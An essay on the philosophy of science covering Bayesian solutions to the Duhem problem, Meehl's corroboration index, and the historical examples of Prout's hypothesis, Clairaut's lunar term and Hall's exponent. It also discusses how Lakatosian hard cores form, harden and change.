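If Laplace's calculation had been right, the same inputs would have raised the probability of T to 0.996 and that of H to 0.964, according to *The Duhem Problem* (2018), a thesis chapter on the Bayesian proposals. The success would have multiplied the odds of T by about 30, whereas the failure divided them by 1.03. If every failure involved a new auxiliary with the same standing as H, more than a hundred failures would be needed to cancel one such success. This gives some support to Lakatos's view that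 a programme needs confirmed predictions only intermittently.

Dorling wrote in a passage of his 1979 paper, which *The Duhem Problem* quotes, that he was attacking the "cavalier attitude" that Lakatos, Feyerabend and some of Kuhn's followers took to refutations. He thought it reasonable to disregard a refutation only under strict conditions, including that the theory's probability is well above one half and that no plausible rival readily explains the anomaly. His formula shows how much the second condition matters. The table gives the new probability of T when it starts at 0.9.

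| Prior of H | r = 1/50 | r = 1/2 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

Newton's theory was safe because its serious rivals could not explain the Moon's acceleration either. If they had all predicted it, and astronomers had been nearly certain of the auxiliary hypothesis H, confidence in the theory would have collapsed. Lakatos also said that anomalies become dangerous only when there is an alternative. On the Bayesian account, however, the alternative only has to be plausible and make the result likely, even if it has not predicted anything new.

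Dorling uses the same reasoning to explain why protecting a core is usually less reasonable in the social sciences. Marx predicted that workers' living standards would fall under capitalism. To predict a revolution, he had to be almost certain of his auxiliary assumptions, for example that workers could not gain much power within the system. Dorling also claims that rival theories made rising living standards almost certain, which puts Marx in the bottom right-hand corner of the table. This seems wrong for the nineteenth century, when many economists followed Malthus and Ricardo in expecting wages to return to subsistence level. But even if only half of the rivals' probability belonged to theories that predicted rising standards, a theory that began at 0.9 would still fall to 0.15.

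### Prout's hypothesis in numbers

In *Scientific Reasoning* (1989), Colin Howson and Peter Urbach applied Dorling's method to Prout's programme, which Lakatos had admired. Let t be Prout's hypothesis that atomic weights are whole multiples of hydrogen's, and a the auxiliary hypothesis that chemists' methods were accurate enough to reveal the exact values. The evidence e is an early measurement of chlorine's weight as 35.83, when Prout's hypothesis required 36. Howson and Urbach judged that chemists such as Prout and his supporter Thomas Thomson were fairly sure of t and thought a was somewhat more likely to be true than false, so they set the priors at 0.9 for t and 0.6 for a. They treated the two hypotheses as independent.

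| Combination | Prior | Probability of e | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| t and a both true | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| t true, a false | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.0072 |
| t false, a true | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.0006 |
| both false | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.0004 |

A probability of 0.01 follows if chlorine's weight is equally likely to be any hundredth between two whole numbers. The value of 0.02 is higher because a slightly inaccurate measurement of a true weight of 36 is more likely to land near 36 than far from it.

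The products add up to 0.0082. The posterior of t is 0.0072/0.0082, or 0.878, and the posterior of a is 0.0006/0.0082, or 0.073. These match the results that *The Duhem Problem* reports from the book. Howson and Urbach concluded that Prout and Thomson had been rational to keep the hypothesis and adjust the measurements. They added that the result is robust. With a prior of 0.7 for t, the posteriors are 0.65 for t and 0.21 for a, so most of the blame still falls on the auxiliary.

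But other, equally reasonable inputs lead to the opposite verdict. Suppose a chemist gives t a prior of only 0.5 and thinks that e has a probability of 0.02 whenever t is false. The case where t is true and a is false now contributes 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.004, and the two cases where t is false together contribute 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01. The posterior of t is 0.004/0.014, or about 0.29, while a falls only to about 0.43. Both changes matter, because lowering the prior alone would have left t at 0.44.

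*The Duhem Problem* objects that Continental chemists were always sceptical of Prout, so 0.9 describes at best one group of chemists in Britain. It also questions whether t and a are independent. The nearly whole numbers that made Prout's hypothesis attractive came from the same methods that chemists were now supposed to distrust. If a falls to 0.07, it seems odd that t should keep almost all the support it drew from those measurements. The objection is reasonable but probably not decisive, because a is the claim that the methods were exact, and methods with an error of one per cent could still show that many weights lie close to whole numbers.

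The input of 0.02 has another consequence, which Howson and Urbach's verdict does not bring out. Once a chemist has blamed the methods for chlorine's fractional weight, a second fractional weight with the same probabilities raises t from 0.88 to about 0.93. This is defensible if the second weight is also close to a whole number, but it would be absurd if the weight were about halfway between two, as chlorine's turned out to be when Stas measured it as 35.46.

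The calculation helps to explain how Stas and Marignac could disagree about the same measurements. Suppose both initially gave Prout's hypothesis, t, a probability of 0.9. Suppose both also gave a value like 35.46 a probability of 0.005 if t was true and the methods were faulty, and 0.01 if t was false. If Stas trusted the methods at 0.95, his confidence in t should have dropped to about 0.18. If Marignac, who doubted that compounds contain their elements in exact proportions, trusted them at only 0.6, his should have dropped to 0.64. These numbers are invented, but in this example the disagreement is over the auxiliary hypothesis, which is where Marignac placed it. The calculation doesn't show which of them was right about the methods.

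### Who supplies the numbers?

This is Deborah Mayo's main complaint. In *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, Mayo (1996) calls the exercise "Dorling's Homework Problem", in which the philosopher already knows whom the scientists blamed and has to find probabilities that give the same answer. Swapping T and the auxiliary throughout the inputs shifts the blame to Newton's theory. She thinks Duhem's problem then becomes the problem of justifying the probabilities. She doubts, for instance, that anyone can say what odds a typical opponent of Newton would have accepted on the size of the Moon's acceleration before its discovery.

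Dorling had partly answered this in 1982. He reversed only the priors, with 0.6 for T and 0.9 for H, and found that T fell to 0.56 and H to 0.067. T still survived, even though it had started as the less probable hypothesis. To reverse the verdict, one must also assume that the Moon's acceleration would have been easy to explain without Newton's theory, which would have been a mistake about physics. Laplace had shown, for example, that theories in which gravity takes time to travel make the effect far too large unless gravity moves enormously faster than light. Judgements about what the rivals predict are therefore not purely subjective, though the weight to give to theories that nobody has yet thought of remains a guess.

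Mayo's criticism of the figure of 0.003 is harder to answer. She argues that a failed prediction may show only that scientists have not ruled out an error in the auxiliary, which is much weaker than showing that the auxiliary is false. On her account, scientists may blame T only if the auxiliary has passed a severe test, meaning one that it would very probably have failed if it were false. The assumption about tidal friction had passed no such test, so astronomers were not justified in blaming Newton's theory. But they also needed positive evidence of tidal friction before they could name it as the cause.

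Part of the trouble is that Dorling's model contains only one auxiliary, H, which therefore takes nearly all the blame. Suppose we add a second auxiliary, that the ancient eclipse records are reliable, give it a prior of 0.9, and assume that bad records could explain the result as easily as tidal friction could. The probability of H then falls only to about 0.13, while that of T stays at about 0.90. The core theory remains probable, but the calculation no longer comes close to proving that the tides were responsible.

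Bayesians often reply to worries about priors that differences of opinion shrink as evidence accumulates, but in cases like Prout's this depends on the kind of evidence. Further weighings by the same methods would not have settled the disagreement between Stas and Marignac, which was about those methods. They needed a separate test of the auxiliary a, and chemists did not get a decisive one until the work on isotopes. Mayo's advice to test the auxiliary was therefore right for a chemist in 1860. It is also compatible with Bayes's rule, which shows why such a test would matter so much.

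Michael Strevens tried in 2001 to reduce the number of guesses. He asked how much confidence in the core should fall when a scientist learns only that the core and the auxiliary are not both true. If they were independent beforehand, the answer is

new P(t) = P(t) × (1 − P(a)) / (1 − P(t) × P(a)).

If the core has a prior of 0.9 and the auxiliary 0.6, the core falls to 0.78 and the auxiliary to 0.13. The formula does not require an estimate of how probable the evidence is on each combination, and it implies that the better-supported assumption keeps a larger share of its probability. It gives 0.29 for the sceptical chemist above, because that chemist thought the measurement equally probable on every combination it did not rule out.

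Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected in 2005 that this simplification is much stronger than it looks, since a scientist usually learns more from a result than that some combination has failed. In Howson and Urbach's example, the measurement was 35.83, not just "something other than 36", and the extra information raises the core's probability from 0.78 to 0.88. Strevens replied that they had misread him, and that he had meant to isolate the part of the effect that comes from refuting the combination, without claiming that this is always the whole effect. This reply saves the formula but makes it much less convenient, because a scientist who wants the total effect must still estimate how well each surviving combination predicts the result.

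Lakatos was scornful of probabilistic accounts of science, and wrote that one such programme "never even started" as a way of doing history. Hartmann (2024) doubts that Dorling's solution would have impressed Lakatos, but defends Bayesianism as a progressive research programme in the methodology of science, where it helps to analyse scientific reasoning. Hartmann claims less for it as a tool for historians. Dietrich and Honenberger (2020), in *Duhem's problem revisited*, propose judging any solution by how well it accommodates the kinds of information that bear on where the fault lies. The Bayesian method does well by this standard because it can take account of a theory's past record, its rivals' predictions and separate tests of the auxiliary. It gives scientists less help in deciding how good a past record has to be.

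### Meehl's track record

In *Appraising and Amending Theories*, the psychologist Paul Meehl, whose criticism of his own field Lakatos had cited, gave the name "Lakatosian defense" to keeping the core and changing something else after a failed prediction (Meehl, 1990). He considered this worthwhile only if the theory had already made precise and unexpected predictions that turned out right, or nearly right. He compared such a record to money in the bank, which a theory's supporters can spend on surviving a failure. Much like Lakatos, he also required the change to follow from the core's own ideas and lead to new predictions. *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science* discusses a commentary by the psychologist Donald Campbell, who saw Meehl's position as a combination of Popper's falsificationism and Lakatos's idea of progress. Meehl's requirement of earlier success was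 an addition to Lakatos's own test, which concerned what a change leads to.

Meehl suggested a rough way to score the record. Let S be the range of results that seemed possible before anyone considered the theory, I the width of the range that the theory allows, and D the distance by which the observation misses that range. The score for one prediction is

(1 − I/S) × (1 − D/S).

The first factor is higher for riskier predictions, and the second is higher for more accurate ones. Suppose a measurement could fall anywhere from 0 to 100. A theory that predicts a value between 40 and 44 scores 0.96 × 0.97, or about 0.93, if the result is 47. A theory that predicts only "more than 50" scores 0.5 if the result is 60. A precise prediction that narrowly misses can therefore score higher than a vague one that succeeds. The score depends on the choice of S, which may be disputed, but any judgement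 that a prediction was risky also depends on that choice.

Dorling used Bayes's rule to reach a similar conclusion about near misses. Einstein and Wander de Haas designed an experiment to test the idea that magnetism comes from tiny electric currents circulating inside matter. The size of the effect turned out to differ from their prediction by a factor of two, and physicists could not explain the discrepancy until later developments in quantum theory. They still took the experiment as strong support for the idea, because an effect so close to the predicted one would have been very surprising if magnetism had nothing to do with circulating charges.

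Meehl thought that most theories in clinical, social and personality psychology had no such record. In *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks* (1978), he complained that scientists neither refute nor confirm these theories, which fade away as people lose interest. He put much of the blame on how psychologists used significance tests. A researcher predicts, for example, that anxious children will do worse than calm ones at some task. The test assumes a null hypothesis, that the true difference is zero, and calculates how often chance alone would then produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. If that would happen less than 5 per cent of the time, the researcher rejects the null hypothesis and counts the result in favour of the theory.

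The difficulty, as Lakatos had noted, is that a researcher with a large enough sample can nearly always reject the null hypothesis. Meehl and David Lykken tested every pair of fifteen characteristics, such as religion, birth order, and interests, in some 57,000 Minnesota high-school students. All 105 pairs showed a statistically significant association. If two groups differ by only a twentieth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much individuals vary, a test with 50 people in each group will usually miss the difference, because it is only about a quarter of its standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. With 10,000 people in each group, the difference is about three and a half standard errors, and the test will nearly always find it.

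If a theory predicts only which group will score higher, its prediction therefore has about an even chance of being right in a large study, even if the theory is worthless. In Bayesian terms, such a success can at most double the theory's odds, whereas the agreement that Laplace seemed to have found would have multiplied the odds of Newton's theory by thirty. Ten such successes would multiply the odds by about a thousand if they were independent, but Meehl argued that many other explanations predict the same directions. Anxious children may do worse because they slept badly or because their families are poorer, and a dozen studies finding that they do worse do little to separate these explanations from the researcher's theory.

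Meehl still saw a use for significance tests, because a theory that predicts a particular number improves its record by passing one. By this standard Prout's supporters had little record to appeal to in 1816, since Prout had obtained his whole numbers partly by generous rounding. In 1901 the physicist Robert Strutt calculated that the atomic weights then known had only about one chance in a thousand of lying so close to whole numbers by accident. Such a record of near misses would have justified defending the idea of a common building block against the measurements of chlorine, but not defending the claim that every atomic weight is exactly a whole number.

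## How a hard core forms and changes

Lakatos wrote almost nothing about where a hard core comes from, though any rule for dividing blame between core and auxiliaries assumes that scientists already have one. In a footnote to his main paper he remarks that a hard core, unlike Athena in the Greek myth, is not born complete but develops gradually through "a long, preliminary process of trial and error". He adds that he will not discuss the process.

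Lakatos thought that if a programme stops anticipating new facts, scientists may have to abandon its hard core, which "may crumble under certain conditions". Poincaré, as Lakatos understood him, held instead that scientists can keep such assumptions by convention whatever happens. Duhem also allowed that a core could crumble, but only on aesthetic grounds, according to Lakatos, who thought the grounds were mainly logical and empirical.

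On this account a core forms and then stays fixed until scientists eventually abandon it. In *Scientific Change*, Laudan and colleagues (1986) collected philosophers' claims about "guiding assumptions", a neutral term that covers both Kuhn's paradigms and Lakatos's programmes. They list Lakatos and Kuhn as holding that the central elements never change until scientists abandon the whole set. Larry Laudan himself held that these elements sometimes change piecemeal, and I. B. Cohen that they may change almost beyond recognition. The list also has Lakatos holding that guiding assumptions are explicit from the outset, and it cites the same few pages in which his footnote appears. Lakatos could consistently hold both that a core takes time to form and that it is explicit from the outset if a programme begins only when its core has finished forming.

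Lakatos's main example makes it hard to say when a hard core formed. In his reconstruction, Newton derived the inverse-square law while working on the first planetary model, which had one planet and a fixed Sun. The law belongs to the hard core, so the core was still incomplete when Newton began building the protective belt.

The historical record supports the same conclusion. Smith's *Closing the Loop* lists seven methods of calculating planetary positions that Newton knew when he started the *Principia*. All seven used ellipses and were accurate to about five arcminutes. They differed mainly in how they placed a planet on its ellipse at a given time. Hooke in 1679 and Halley in 1684 had asked Newton what path a body follows under an inverse-square force. Halley registered Newton's nine-page reply with the Royal Society in December 1684. Shortly afterwards Newton added a passage explaining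 that planets do not move in exact ellipses or follow the same orbit twice, because each orbit depends on the motions of all the planets. His answer to a question about one orbiting body was turning into a theory of how all bodies attract each other, so any date for when the core formed would be somewhat arbitrary.

### Hardening in economics

The economist E. Roy Weintraub has described in more detail how a core forms, using the case of general equilibrium theory, which deals with how the prices of all the goods in an economy depend on one another. Léon Walras, who taught at Lausanne in the late nineteenth century, represented an economy by a set of equations in which supply equals demand in every market. He argued that prices satisfying all the equations exist because there were as many equations as unknowns.

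Having as many equations as unknowns does not guarantee a meaningful solution. Suppose that at price p buyers want 1 − p units of a good and sellers offer 2 + p. Setting demand equal to supply gives one equation in one unknown, but the solution is p = −½, and a negative price makes no sense here. In Vienna in the 1930s, Karl Schlesinger proposed instead that in equilibrium either supply equals demand, or supply exceeds demand and the price is zero. With this condition the example has an equilibrium at p = 0, where buyers want one unit and sellers offer two. Abraham Wald then proved that certain systems of this kind always have a solution.

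HET Website's *The Neo-Walrasian General Equilibrium School* describes two revivals of general equilibrium theory in the 1930s. One took place among the mathematicians and economists of the Vienna Colloquium. The other took place at the London School of Economics, Chicago and Harvard, and owed more to Vilfredo Pareto. In 1954 Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu published a more general proof that a competitive equilibrium exists, which began from the choices of individual consumers and firms, and Lionel McKenzie published a related one. Weintraub's history of this work, *On the Existence of a Competitive Equilibrium*, covers 1930 to 1954.

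In *The neo-Walrasian program is empirically progressive*, Weintraub (1988) calls the development of these proofs a "hardening" of the programme's hard core. On his reconstruction, the core includes the assumptions that people have preferences, that they independently make the best choices open to them, that markets are connected, and that economists should explain outcomes in terms of equilibrium. The proofs showed that precise versions of these assumptions were consistent with one another, so economists working on particular markets could take them for granted. *Rise and Fall of the Walrasian Program in Economics* quotes Weintraub's 1974 judgement that the system was "the most complete existing model of economic behavior".

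The episode fits Lakatos's footnote well, because the attempt to prove that an equilibrium exists changed what economists meant by one. But Weintraub and Lakatos mean different things by a "hard" core. An existence proof shows that a set of assumptions is consistent. It does not show that any actual economy behaves as they describe, and it does not stop anyone from blaming them when a prediction fails. A core can also be protected without being this precise, as Prout's supporters protected a much vaguer one. The philosopher Alexander Rosenberg objected that, even if Weintraub had reconstructed the core correctly, the real issues concerned the theories in the protective belt. Rosenberg seems to be right about progress, since an existence theorem predicts nothing about prices or employment.

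It is also unclear who hardened the core. According to *Arrow and Debreu Dehomogenized*, the two men had different interests in the existence proof, and the 1954 article was a compromise from which they drew different lessons. Neither held the view that the profession later called the Arrow–Debreu model, and each tried to counter what others saw as its limitations. Lakatos wrote that a core is irrefutable by its proponents' decision. In this case the protection seems to have come from later economists who taught the model and built on it, and probably nobody made a decision. (Later philosophers have explained this kind of hardening by selection among rival assumptions and by the amount of other work that comes to rest on them.)

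### Clairaut's extra term

Alan Musgrave, one of Lakatos's former students, argued in 1976 that the Newtonians had made no such decision either. His evidence was that people working in Newton's programme had proposed changes to the law of gravitation, which Lakatos placed in the hard core. Allan (2016), in *Imre Lakatos: A Critical Appraisal*, accepts the objection.

The best-known proposal came from a problem with the Moon's orbit. The Moon's apogee, the point of its orbit furthest from the Earth, travels round the Earth about once every nine years. According to IMCCE's *Une breve histoire de la mecanique celeste I* (2022), Newton's theory seemed to give an advance of only 1°31′28″ per revolution of the Moon, so a full circuit would take eighteen years. Leonhard Euler, Jean le Rond d'Alembert and Alexis Clairaut all tried to remove the discrepancy and at first failed.

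Clairaut then proposed adding a 1/r³ term to Newton's law, at a public meeting of the Paris Academy of Sciences on 15 November 1747 (Bodenmann 2010, *The 18th-century battle over lunar motion*). Yet he had taken part in the Lapland expedition that confirmed Newton's view that the Earth is flattened at the poles, and Whewell thought he had done more than almost anyone to establish Newton's doctrines.

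The extra term was meant to matter for the Moon and almost vanish at greater distances. Its size relative to ordinary gravity is proportional to 1/r, so it is about 390 times less important at the Sun's distance from the Earth than at the Moon's. A term that is a fraction ε of ordinary gravity rotates a nearly circular orbit by about 180ε degrees per revolution, so a term less than one per cent as strong as ordinary gravity (ε of about 0.0085) would supply the missing 1.5 degrees.

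The naturalist Buffon objected that the Moon and a falling apple would no longer obey the same law. He misread Clairaut, who was proposing a single law for all distances, with Newton's as a special case. Murdocke (1751) called their argument a "warm dispute" in *A Letter from the Rev. Patrick Murdocke*. Euler made a better objection, that the extra term would be too large for Mercury, which is close to the Sun. Modern figures support him. Mercury is about 150 times as far from the Sun as the Moon is from the Earth, so if the same law governs the Sun's pull, ε is about 0.000056 there. This would turn Mercury's orbit by some 36 arcseconds per revolution, or more than four degrees per century. The total observed motion of its perihelion against the stars is less than a sixth of a degree per century.

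Euler nevertheless agreed that Newton's law needed correcting. D'Alembert preferred to keep the law and suggested that a magnetic force also acts on the Moon. In Lakatos's terms, two of the three leading mathematicians who faced this anomaly blamed the core, and one blamed the protective belt.

On 17 May 1749 Clairaut announced that the inverse-square law gave the right motion after all. His earlier approximation had left out some small terms that turned out to be important. Euler wanted to see the method, so he persuaded the St Petersburg Academy to make the Moon's motion its prize question. He received Clairaut's entry in February 1751, spent March checking it, and then worked out his own explanation using Newton's law. Merz (1906) writes that Newton's theory "reigned supreme" from Clairaut's announcement onward.

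A defender of Lakatos could count this episode as a success for the negative heuristic, since the error was in an auxiliary assumption about which terms one could ignore. But Buffon, who acted most like a scientist following that rule, defended the inverse square on metaphysical grounds and contributed nothing to the mathematics. According to Whewell, Clairaut discovered that Newton's law was sufficient while working out the consequences of his own alternative, in which case considering a change to the core helped to save it.

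### Hall's exponent

Mercury's orbit later led to a much smaller proposed change. Hall's *A Suggestion in the Theory of Mercury* (1894) reviewed the explanations astronomers had offered for the extra 43 arcseconds per century in the planet's motion. Observers had not confirmed any planet inside Mercury's orbit, and the Sun was too nearly spherical for its shape to be the cause. A law borrowed from Wilhelm Weber's electrodynamics accounted for only a small part of the extra motion. Hall concluded that no explanation remained and asked whether the inverse-square law was exact.

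Let the Sun's pull be proportional to 1/rⁿ. A planet on a nearly circular orbit moves slightly in and out as it goes round. If it goes round with angular speed ω, its distance from the Sun oscillates with angular frequency ω√(3 − n). The journey from the nearest point to the furthest takes half an oscillation, and in that time the planet turns through the apsidal angle

θ = π/√(3 − n).

If n is exactly 2, θ is π, or 180 degrees. The nearest and furthest points then lie on opposite sides of the Sun, and the orbit closes. If n is 2 + δ, where δ is very small, θ is about π(1 + δ/2), and the planet turns through about 2π + πδ between one nearest point and the next. Setting πδ equal to Mercury's unexplained motion per revolution, 5.02 × 10⁻⁷ radians, gives Hall's exponent of about 2.00000016.

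ThatsMaths' *Mercury's Mercurial Orbit* (2022) notes that such a slight change would hardly affect the other planets. The extra turn per revolution is the same for nearly circular orbits of any size, so the total depends on how many revolutions a body makes. Over a century, the total is about 17 arcseconds for Venus, 10 for the Earth and 5.5 for Mars.

The Moon was a better test, and Hall himself had named it as a body whose motion might reveal a flaw in Newton's law. It makes about 1,337 revolutions in a century, so under Hall's proposal its perigee, the point nearest the Earth, should gain almost 140 arcseconds in that time. The perigee's whole motion over a century is about 4,070 degrees, or 14.7 million arcseconds. To detect the gain, astronomers had to calculate the motion Newton's law predicts to better than one part in 100,000. Clairaut had at first got this motion wrong by a factor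 of two, but Ernest Brown's lunar theory reached the required accuracy in the early twentieth century. His calculation from the inverse-square law agreed with observation too closely to leave room for Hall's addition, which ruled the proposal out.

ThatsMaths calls Hall's change ad hoc because it did not improve understanding of celestial motion. This charge needs qualifying under Lakatos's definitions because the change had new content, predicting a definite shift for the Moon and for every planet. But the prediction for the Moon was false, and the only justification for the change was its fit to Mercury.

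Allan thinks this lack of a reason explains why Newtonians kept the inverse square. Light from a lamp spreads over spheres whose area grows as r², so its intensity falls as 1/r², and physicists could picture gravity in a similar way. Electric and magnetic forces turned out to follow the same rule. An exponent of 2.00000016 could not have been explained this way. This is a plausible reason for reluctance to change the law, although it did not deter Clairaut. Strong enough evidence could outweigh it, so being reluctant for this reason is different from deciding to treat the law as irrefutable.

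Smith gives a more convincing account of what astronomers were doing. They used the law of gravity as a working assumption to find out which other forces or bodies were affecting the planets. When calculation and observation disagreed, they looked for a physical source of the discrepancy, which had to have other effects they could check. They then added this source to the calculation and looked for any smaller discrepancy that remained. Smith argues that this procedure tested the law severely even though the astronomers presupposed it, because a seriously mistaken law would not have kept leading them to sources that independent evidence confirmed. Newton had written that the theory was open to revision.

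On Smith's account, astronomers had good reason to look for other causes of a discrepancy before questioning the law of gravity, and good reason to question it when they ran out of other causes. Clairaut and Hall both questioned it at that point. Lakatos was right that Newtonians usually blamed the protective belt, but it seems wrong to describe their practice as a decision never to blame the hard core.

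### Laudan's research traditions

In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), Laudan introduced an alternative unit that can be revised, the research tradition. A research tradition is a set of general assumptions about what a field contains and how scientists should investigate it. According to Godfrey-Smith (2020), Lakatos's hard core never changes, whereas Laudan allows ideas to move in and out of the core.

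Laudan agreed that at any given time scientists cannot reject some assumptions without leaving the tradition, but he thought that the set of these assumptions changes. Absolute space and time were central to the Newtonian tradition in the eighteenth century but not by the middle of the nineteenth. He made a similar point about Marxism, whose essential doctrines in the late nineteenth century differed from those of fifty years later. A tradition survives these changes because each stage keeps most of what was central to the stage before.

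Laudan's account describes Clairaut better than Lakatos's does. If the inverse-square law is part of the hard core that defines Newton's programme, Clairaut left the programme in 1747 and rejoined it eighteen months later. In Laudan's terms, he remained a Newtonian while he doubted one of the tradition's assumptions.

Gholson and Barker (1985), in *Kuhn, Lakatos, and Laudan*, side with Laudan, arguing that historians cannot find a single core principle that Copernicus, Kepler, Galileo and Newton all accepted, although the four were clearly developing one body of ideas. Copernicus shared some principles with Kepler and others with Galileo, and Newton shared some with each of them. This seems overstated, since all four believed that the Earth turns on its axis and goes round the Sun. But those two claims omit most of what they used to calculate the planets' motions. Copernicus and Galileo kept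 circular orbits, which Kepler replaced with ellipses, and Newton added a force that none of the others had.

A tradition can also contain several competing theories at the same time. Gholson and Barker's example is the physics of light in the second quarter of the nineteenth century. The theorists all assumed that light is a wave in an elastic aether, a substance that fills space, but they could develop contradictory theories from that assumption. Lakatos's series of theories has no obvious place for such rivals, because each theory replaces the one before.

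This flexibility makes it harder to say where a tradition stops. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Rationality* describes the notion of a tradition as still somewhat fuzzy, especially when historians apply it to actual cases. Philosophers need to know which successes belong to which tradition before they can say that one is doing better than another, even if, as Laudan could reply, the history is fuzzy too.

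### Does a changed core make a new programme?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the hard core as the features that are essential for membership in a programme. This leads to a difficulty, which one can set out as an argument:

1. The hard core defines a programme.
2. Scientists sometimes change the hard core.
3. Therefore, when they change it, they begin a new programme.

Accepting the conclusion would make programmes so short that many would have hardly any record to judge, and a scientist could escape a poor record by altering the core a little. Hall's failure, for example, would not count against Newton's programme, but would belong to a separate programme whose whole record was one false prediction.

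Lakatos did not keep to this conclusion. He wrote that the discovery of isotopes "stretched" the concept of a pure element, and that this changed Prout's research programme. Elsewhere he describes Frederick Soddy's contribution as a creative shift in the programme's positive heuristic, which would leave the hard core unchanged. In both places he credits the success to Prout's programme. If a new programme had begun with Soddy, Prout's would have ended without explaining chlorine.

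A historian can avoid the conclusion by making the core narrower. If Newton's core contains only the claim that bodies attract each other with a force that depends on their masses and the distance between them, the exponent belongs to the protective belt, and Clairaut and Hall changed an auxiliary hypothesis. Hall's proposal is then an unsuccessful step within Newton's programme and slight evidence that the programme was degenerating.

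Successful predictions also give less support to the narrower core. Nobody can predict the return of Halley's comet or the position of Neptune from a law whose exponent is left open. Astronomers would first have to use some observations to set the exponent, and by Worrall's standard those observations would support only the version of the law with that exponent. A core can also be so narrow that rival programmes share it. Copernicus and Newton both held that the Earth and the other planets go round the Sun, but so did Descartes, and Lakatos, Gholson and Barker all treat his programme as a rival to Newton's.

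Historians may also choose a core to suit the outcome. As Allan notes, Lakatos admitted that historians can reconstruct a core only with hindsight, and Feyerabend objected that this leaves room for arbitrary selection. A historian who includes only the assumptions that survived will always find that the core never changed. Prout's programme looks very successful if its core is the idea that atoms have common building blocks, but much less so if the core is the idea that they all consist of hydrogen.

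Another way to avoid the conclusion is to replace the sharp division between core and belt with degrees of centrality. In Newton's programme, the laws of motion were perhaps more central than the exact exponent in the law of gravitation, which was in turn more central than the number of planets. The negative heuristic then becomes advice to be more reluctant to change some assumptions than others, which comes close to giving them different prior probabilities. Whether the programme survived a change, and how much of a later success belongs to it, would also be matters of degree.

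This fits the astronomers' behaviour, but it needs some measure of centrality. Counting the calculations that use an assumption is misleading in Hall's case, because the exponent enters every orbital calculation but his proposed change barely affected most of them. Clairaut's term was under one per cent of gravity at the Moon's distance but would have ruined the theory of Mercury. The disruption a change causes depends on its size and form as well as on which assumption it affects. Without an agreed measure, two historians could use different weights and reach opposite verdicts on the same record.

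For Laudan, two theories belong to the same tradition if a chain of gradual changes connects them, even if the first and last have little in common. Suppose a core contains five assumptions and scientists replace one of the original five in each generation. Each version shares four assumptions with the one before it, but after five replacements none of the originals is left. Even if the tradition was progressive at every step, its final success is no evidence for any of the assumptions it started with.

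Gholson and Barker's history of the psychology of learning shows how much the verdict can depend on this choice. According to the conditioning programme, animals and people learn by gradually strengthening links between particular stimuli and responses. According to the rival cognitive programme, they learn by forming hypotheses and testing them. In the 1930s Kenneth Spence explained several of the cognitive programme's best results in terms of conditioning. In one of these, animals that had learned to choose a circle 15 centimetres across over one of 10 centimetres usually chose the larger again when offered circles of 15 and 20 centimetres, as if they had learned a relation. Spence's theory accounted for this and made the new prediction that the preference would fail with circles of 20 and 25 centimetres. Experiments broadly supported it, and little was heard from the cognitive side for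 about twenty years.

In the 1950s a group of conditioning theorists developed mathematical models in which a learner samples a large number of cues on each trial. In 1957 Irvin Rock reported that college students seemed to learn all at once. William Estes, a leader of the group, investigated this in careful experiments and by 1960 had given up the idea that learning is gradual. The group was also turning to simpler models with only one to three cues at a time. In 1962 Frank Restle, another of its leaders, reinterpreted the cues as hypotheses that the learner selects and tests.

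The same experiments can be interpreted in two ways. If the core defines a programme, the conditioning programme lost and the cognitive programme recovered after two decades of degeneration. If continuity defines it, conditioning theorists made a discovery, and one mathematical tradition improved by correcting its own assumptions. Gholson and Barker use the episode in both ways, first to show that a Lakatosian programme can revive and later to show that cores change.

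Continuity also sets no natural limit on how far a tradition extends. Copernicus kept Ptolemy's circular motions, so a generous historian could trace the chain that ends with Newton back to Ptolemy. The rival Ptolemaic and Copernican programmes would then belong to one tradition, and asking which was more progressive would make little sense.

Tracing continuity is probably the best way to write the history of a group of scientists, since it follows what they changed and why. To decide what their successes support, it is better to name the assumptions from which they derived each prediction. The discovery of Neptune supported the inverse-square law to within the accuracy of the observations, whether or not Clairaut and Hall count as members of Newton's programme.

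Naming the assumptions also helps us understand the change from Newton's theory to Einstein's, in which the core did not survive. Smith points out that the change left intact all the details of the solar system that astronomers had discovered by relying on Newton's law, and the effects they had attributed to those details. For example, Neptune still disturbs Uranus by practically the same amount under Einstein's theory. Lakatos expected the core to last while scientists revised the protective belt, but these parts of the belt remained when Einstein replaced the core in 1915.

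## Selection and entrenchment of core assumptions

Clairaut's extra term lasted eighteen months, while astronomers kept the inverse-square law for more than two centuries. Several philosophers have tried to explain why some central assumptions last much longer than others without supposing that anyone decided to protect them. They compare assumptions to inherited traits, which spread or disappear in a population depending on how they affect survival and reproduction.

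### Variation, selection and inheritance

Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, list Darwin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, the variation must affect survival or reproduction, and offspring must inherit it. In a science, the variants are the different assumptions that researchers in a field work with at the same time, as when Clairaut added a term to the law of gravitation and d'Alembert did not. Anything that affects how many people adopt an assumption helps to select it, including successful predictions, colleagues' approval, jobs and research money. Researchers inherit assumptions through teaching and reading. A field's core can therefore change without anyone changing their mind, because one version attracts more newcomers than another, and that version need not be more accurate.

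In *Human Understanding* (1972), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin treated a discipline as a population of concepts, much as a biologist treats a species as a population of organisms. Members of the discipline propose many variants, and the few that survive professional debate join the stock that students learn. Toulmin acknowledged that variation and selection are "coupled" in science, unlike in biology. Scientists propose a new idea because they expect it to solve a problem, whereas mutations arise whether or not they would be useful.

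Donald Campbell's version was more general and emphasized this difference less. He held that all growth of knowledge, from an animal's trial and error to physics, depends on "blind variation and selective retention". In *Evolution and the Metabolism of Error*, the philosopher William Wimsatt quotes Campbell's claim that selection underlies every fit between a system and its environment. Campbell used "blind" to mean that nobody knows beforehand which variant will work, not that all variants are equally likely.

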